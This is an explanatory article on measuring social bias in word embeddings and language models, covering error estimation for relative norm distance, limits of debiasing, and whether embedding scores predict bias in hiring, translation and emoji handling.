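The narrow shaded bands around the trends in Garg and colleagues' charts come only from bootstrapping the neutral words, so they leave out errors from the group words, the documents and the training run. These errors can shift every neutral word's score in the same direction. Suppose the scores of 76 occupations have a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of their average is then 0.05/√76, or about 0.006, and a 95% band extends about 0.011 on either side. If noise in the women's vectors adds 0.02 to every score, the whole band moves up by 0.02 without getting wider. For comparison, the reported trend for words about competence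 was 0.005 per decade.

A more useful check here is Garg and colleagues' finding that the group words, apart from the Russian surnames, stayed about equally scattered over the century. If the women's vectors had become as noisy as in the table above, the variance of each number would have risen by about 0.00024 in an embedding with 300 numbers per word. That is a tenth of the height of their chart, so it should have been visible. Large changes in noise therefore probably don't explain the trends.

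But steady variance doesn't rule out frequency effects. If all the words on a list become more common together, the whole list can move towards other common words without its variance changing. Steady variance also doesn't show that a different sample of books would have given the same averages.

### A fuller test

A study that has the original text could cover most of these errors with the following steps:

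1. **Resample and retrain.** Draw the documents of each decade at random with replacement, train a new embedding with a new random start, and recalculate the score. Antoniak and Mimno found that about 20 repetitions are enough. The spread of the results gives an error band that includes both the documents and the training.
2. **Swap the group labels.** Exchange "brother" with "sister", "man" with "woman" and so on, in every possible combination, and count how often the score is as far from zero as the real one.
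3. **Add control words.** For each neutral word, choose several words that are equally common in that decade but have nothing to do with people, and subtract their average score.
4. **Shuffle the text.** Put each decade's words in random order, retrain, and see whether the shuffled decades show the same trend as the real ones.

Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging over embeddings trained on resampled text, but Green and colleagues found that resampling doubles the upward error in squared distances. It's safer to average the score over several training runs on the full text and use the resampled embeddings only for the error band.

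In the second step, singulars and plurals must be shuffled together. "Brother" and "brothers" have such similar vectors that they hardly count as separate evidence. Green and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which every observation appeared twice. When there was no real difference, a test that shuffled the copies separately still found a "significant" one 73% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Shuffling the copies together reduced this to 4%. If the four pronouns also stay together, the 2018 gender lists contain nine independent sets, which can be swapped in 512 ways, enough for a p-value as low as 0.004.

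Swapping labels alone isn't sufficient. Because "he" is more common than "she", the swap changes frequency along with gender, so a pure frequency effect could pass the test. The control words help correct for this. They are compared with the same group vectors as the occupations, so they should show the same frequency effect and the same offset caused by the scatter of the lists. Subtracting their score removes most of both effects, along with any real tendency of the text to associate everything with men.

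None of these steps tests the choice of group words, which mattered so much in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

Resampling takes little computing. Twenty resamples for each of nine decades would mean training 180 embeddings. Valentini and colleagues needed between half an hour and 1.2 hours for each pass of word2vec through 1.2 billion words on a desktop computer, and a decade of COHA is far smaller. Getting the full text may be harder. Researchers who have only the finished vectors can still swap the labels, and add control words if they know how common each word was.

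## Does the score say how an AI system will treat people?

Relative norm distance measures associations in a word embedding, not how a system that uses the embedding will treat people. An association can hurt someone only if a system uses the embedding, the association changes the system's output, and that output affects the person.

### From a vector to a rejected applicant

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) describes how a word embedding could lead to discrimination against women in hiring. Suppose a company trains a résumé classifier on past decisions that favoured men. The classifier isn't given anyone's gender, but it learns to rate résumés higher when they contain words that mostly appear on men's résumés. Other male-leaning words lie near those words in the embedding, so they raise a résumé's rating too, and the company turns down qualified women.

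How a hiring classifier treats applicants depends on more than the word embedding it uses. A simple classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight learned from the training data, then adds up the results. Suppose two words differ by 0.1 along the direction from women's words to men's. If the classifier's weight along that direction is 5, the difference adds 0.5 to the logarithm of the odds of an interview, which raises a 50% chance to 62%. If the weight is 0, the difference has no effect, even though the relative norm distance is the same in both cases.

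*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviews 146 papers on bias in language software. It distinguishes *allocational harms*, where a system distributes jobs or loans unfairly, from *representational harms*, where it demeans a group or ignores its existence. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite effects on tasks like résumé screening as a motivation without measuring those effects.

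### Do embedding scores predict bias in applications?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether the bias measured in an embedding correlates with bias in a system that uses it. They trained embeddings with word2vec and with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word. They then strengthened or weakened the stereotypes in the embeddings, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. Each time, they measured the embedding's bias, put the embedding into a working system and checked how well the system served different groups.

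One task was working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may wrongly decide that "she" is the nurse. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For both tasks, the team compared groups on precision (how many of the system's detections are right) and recall (how many of the real cases it finds). They show the correlations as scatter plots and describe their strength in words:

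| Task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, English | Moderate positive | None |
| Hate speech by gender, English | None overall | None overall |
| Hate speech by gender, Spanish | None | Moderate negative for precision |
| Hate speech against migrants, Spanish | None overall | None overall |

The English hate speech results summarized as "none overall" were mixed. For recall, the correlation was positive when the team moved the finished vectors and negative when they changed the training text. The gender gap also depended on which program produced the vectors. Before any changes, the detector's precision with fastText was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, but with word2vec, trained on the same tweets, it was 4 points lower for men.

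The team used WEAT's effect size, so they have no direct evidence about relative norm distance. The two could behave differently, because halving every association shrinks relative norm distance but leaves WEAT's effect size unchanged. If a system responds to the size of an association, relative norm distance might predict that system's behaviour slightly better. But it can't be used to determine what weights a system will learn, and its uncertain zero point is another problem. Anyone who uses it to predict a system's behaviour would have to show that it works for that system.

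Part of the mismatch came from the word lists. Words about careers and the arts have little to do with hate speech, so there was no strong reason to expect a correlation. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* repeated the comparison with words taken from each application's test data. It found moderate to high correlations for some application measures, but little or none for others.

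*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) tested language models that predict people's occupations from short biographies. A measure of the models' internal gender bias accounted for much of the variation in the bias of their predictions when both used the same biographies (r² = 0.567), but almost none when the internal measure used a different dataset (r² = 0.025). Internal scores can therefore predict behaviour when their data closely matches the task, but a researcher who has the task's own test data can usually test the system directly.

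### A score near zero can hide a stereotype

Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiasing method leaves each neutral word equally close to "he" and "she", and to both words in other such pairs. Measured by these distances, the bias is gone, and the relative norm distance for gender in Badilla and colleagues' comparison was 0.00.

Gonen and Goldberg looked instead at how the neutral words relate to one another. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original Google News embedding, leaving out words like "mother", and had a program sort their debiased vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict whether 4,000 others had originally leaned male or female. They repeated both tests on a version of GloVe that confines most gender information to a single number that users can delete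 from each vector.

| Test | Google News, before → after debiasing | GloVe, before → after debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster that matches their original lean | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Words whose original lean the classifier guesses | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it's still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

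Two words can stay almost as similar after the method removes the gender component from their vectors. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.60, and each has a component of 0.3 along the gender direction. Gender contributes only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to their similarity. After the method removes that component and rescales the vectors, their cosine is (0.60 − 0.09)/(1 − 0.09), or about 0.56. They are still neighbours because they share many other contexts.

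These percentages probably overstate how much stereotyping is left. The most male words included "rookie", "training camp" and "teammates", and the most female included "bra" and "breastfeeding". Words about sport would cluster even in an embedding that contained no stereotypes about men. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* similarly objects that nobody knows how far apart such words *should* be, since a word's ordinary meaning partly predicts its stereotype. But a résumé classifier could use words about sport to favour men regardless of why those words cluster.

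In another, more convincing test, Gonen and Goldberg replaced the pronouns and family words with first names. In both debiased embeddings, female names were still associated with family and the arts, and male names with careers, maths and science. A researcher who gets a relative norm distance near zero should therefore repeat the measurement with group words that the debiasing didn't use.

### A translation system

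Hindi pronouns such as "vah" can mean "he" or "she", so a program that translates them into English has to choose a gender or find a neutral wording. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation* (Gupta, Ramesh and Singh, 2021) measured both the embeddings inside such a program and the translations it produced.

| Embedding | Relative norm distance |
|---|---|
| Translation model, English words | 0.066 |
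| Google News | 0.107 |
| Translation model, Hindi words | 0.031 |
| Ready-made Hindi embedding | 0.169 |

On these figures the translation model looks less biased than the ready-made embeddings. But when it translated sentences about occupations, it rarely chose "she":

| System | "He" | "She" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model | 46.6% | 4.5% | 48.9% |
| Google Translate | 57.1% | 16.1% | 26.8% |

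(The categories include related words such as "boy" and "girl". The "he" column is the remainder after the two published shares.)

In the translation test, a system can score better than another while favoring "he" more. The index multiplies the shares of "he" and "she" and adds the neutral share, so the best score is 1. (The printed formula also takes a square root, but the published results leave it out.) The translation model scores 0.51 and Google Translate 0.36, because the translation model is neutral more often. But when the translation model uses a gendered pronoun, it uses "he" 91% of the time, compared with 78% for Google Translate. Which system is fairer depends on whether you care more about avoiding gendered translations or about balancing them.

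The study can't show how well relative norm distance predicts translations, because it has both measurements for only one system. The embedding tests also used words about topics such as careers and maths instead of the occupations in the sentences. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the model's Hindi score is unreliable because many of the words were rare in its training text. They had to change the Hindi word lists where English words had no equivalent. They don't mention scaling the vectors to length one, so the four scores may not be comparable.

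### Emoji with different skin tones

Li and colleagues applied relative norm distance to hand-gesture emoji in emoji2vec, a fixed embedding, and in four small language models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral). For each pair of skin tones, they measured which was closer to a list of words that people rate between 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from unpleasant (0) to pleasant (1). They got one vector per emoji from each language model by giving it the emoji with no surrounding text and taking the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers it computes internally, at the end of the emoji.

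Skin tone made little difference to the scores in emoji2vec. The language models' scores were larger and more varied, and the dark skin tone stood out in Gemma and Mistral. The larger scores may just reflect longer vectors, as with GPT-2, because the published formula includes no scaling.

The result for dark skin in Mistral may have another cause. Language models split text into pieces called tokens, and Mistral uses five tokens for the dark skin tone but two for each of the others. The vector for a dark-skinned emoji may therefore come from a different kind of token. This can't explain the result for Gemma, which uses one token for each tone.

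Other tests in the study gave conflicting results about which skin tones the models favour. With emoji of people in professional roles, WEAT found that lighter skin was associated with "good" emoji in Llama and with "bad" emoji in Mistral. Both results reversed with standard word lists from earlier WEAT research. None of these tests measured how a model responds to people who use the emoji. The most concrete disadvantage in the study is that Mistral uses more tokens for the dark skin tone. Companies often charge by the token, so this tone costs slightly more to process.

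### When the vector depends on the sentence

Researchers can get a single vector for a word from a language model by averaging its vectors across many sentences or by processing the word alone. *ADAPTIVE AXES* (Zeng, Jin and Voigt, 2024) points out that with either method, associations from the model's original training can dominate the result. Someone studying how today's newspapers portray a group might mostly measure what the model had already learned about it.

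To exclude the model's associations with a group's name, Zeng and colleagues hide the name and compute a vector for up to 20 tokens around it. They then measure where this vector lies on scales such as beautiful–ugly. This suits research on texts, but anyone auditing the model itself needs to keep the name, because they are looking for those associations.

Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, audit a model by comparing it with an earlier version of itself. Further training rearranges a model's hidden states, so they describe each sentence by its cosine similarities to 1,000 fixed "anchor" sentences. This gives both versions comparable coordinates. They then calculate:

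bias = average distance to negative sentences − average distance to positive sentences

Like relative norm distance, this is a difference between distances. Suppose sentences about a group are 1.20 from the negative sentences and 1.10 from the positive ones, which gives +0.10. If further training changes the distances to 1.12 and 1.14, the result becomes −0.02. The shift of −0.12 means the group has moved towards the negative sentences. Subtracting the earlier version's result also removes any offset the two versions share.

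The team trained Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on harmless and harmful text, blended the resulting models in different proportions, and compared the shifts with three tests of what the models wrote. The correlation was statistically significant in 15 of 18 settings. It reached −0.84, but for Gemma it was as weak as −0.04. The correlations are negative because a negative shift means more bias. The method also worked on 21 separately trained Llama models, with correlations from −0.38 to −0.87.

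This evidence is much better than the evidence for relative norm distance, and the audit takes about three minutes per model. But the researchers made the models worse on purpose, and they don't know whether the method would detect the side effects of ordinary training. The method also can't identify which groups are affected, and part of the shift may reflect how readily a model refuses requests. Jeliński and colleagues warn that a small shift is not evidence of safety.

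### Testing what models decide

A more direct approach is to have a model make decisions about people and change only each person's group. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) did this in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, using 29 language models and job candidates for 177 occupations. Models with alignment training, which teaches them to follow human norms and preferences, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

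An embedding test would probably have predicted a disadvantage for Black candidates, judging by Caliskan and colleagues' results for names. Employers in past experiments gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses, but the language models favored them.

Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of models before and after alignment training, and found that the training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%. These percentages make the change look larger than it was, because the models hardly responded to anything about the candidates before alignment. The training also increased the weight they gave to qualifications by 235 to 352%. The results still show that later training can greatly change how a model uses a person's gender or race, which is another reason not to infer its decisions from associations in text.

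*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) reports internal differences that did not appear in the models' behaviour. The study identified a direction in the hidden states of three small models that separates sentences by experts from sentences by beginners. Users' positions along this direction varied with gender, race and income, while the difficulty of the models' answers varied mainly with income. A chart caption reports no significant differences by gender or race, but it is unclear which measure the caption refers to. In a hiring test, candidates' positions also varied by group, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

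To test whether the direction affects decisions, they pushed the hidden states along it. One model's hiring rate rose from 50% to 75%, or fell to 25% when they pushed the other way. This shows that a big enough push changes decisions, but not that the natural differences between groups are big enough to do so. Fuentes and Mueller are right that retraining or unusual prompts could make hidden differences affect decisions, but they haven't shown this happening.

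Behavioural tests can miss bias too. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding realistic details to hiring prompts, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced racial and gender gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Neutralizing the directions for race and gender inside the models reduced the gaps in every scenario tested. So internal associations can affect decisions, but the researchers established this by changing the associations and checking the decisions.

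The wider evidence is mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites studies that found weak links between internal and behavioural bias after further training, and others that found stronger links when models respond to prompts. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of the earlier negative results to researchers measuring the two kinds of bias differently. The choice of internal measure also matters. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), the associations in models' answers to prompts predicted their decisions better than embedding scores did.

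One likely reason for the disagreement is that a stereotype affects a model's decisions more when the model has little other information. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) argues that a model may have an association without using it if the relevant evidence is stronger. Wang and colleagues' hiring results are consistent with this. When a profile left out work experience, the models treated women, Black candidates and disabled candidates less favourably than they otherwise would have. A test that uses only complete résumés could miss this effect.

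### Accurate description or reproduced inequality?

Suppose "nurse" is closer to words for women than to words for men, by exactly as much as the share of women in nursing would predict. The score would be the same whether you call this an accurate description of the workforce or a copy of an inequality.

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, defend embeddings as a record of culture. They found that directions such as man–woman and rich–poor correspond closely to the associations people report in surveys and to historical data. A historian would use these associations as evidence, and debiasing the embedding would remove some of that evidence.

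Blodgett and colleagues argue that calling a system "biased" is a moral judgment, so researchers should explain what harm it does, to whom and why. This argument doesn't conflict with using embeddings to study history. Their review was about bias in language software, so they left out the study by Garg and colleagues, which used such software to measure bias in text or the real world. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues likewise accept WEAT as a descriptive tool for social science but advise against using it to judge AI systems.

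The main disagreement is about embeddings in products, where accuracy is a weak defence. If 90% of nurses are women and a translation program turns every nurse of unknown gender into "she", it will be right 90% of the time, compared with the 50% it would get by guessing. But it will be wrong about every male nurse, and its translations will make nursing look like a profession with no men. A neutral translation would avoid both problems. The defence is even weaker for hiring software, because the share of nurses who are women is no evidence of whether a particular man would be a good nurse.

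Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harms matter even when nobody loses a job, because language helps pass on beliefs about groups and justify their unequal positions. On this view, a program that always refers to nurses as women and surgeons as men does harm just by repeating the pattern. A defender could reply that a true generalization about an occupation doesn't demean anyone, and that a claim about its effects on readers needs evidence from readers. Relative norm distance doesn't measure those effects, and a more accurate version wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the two sides can accept the same scores and still disagree about what a program should do with them.
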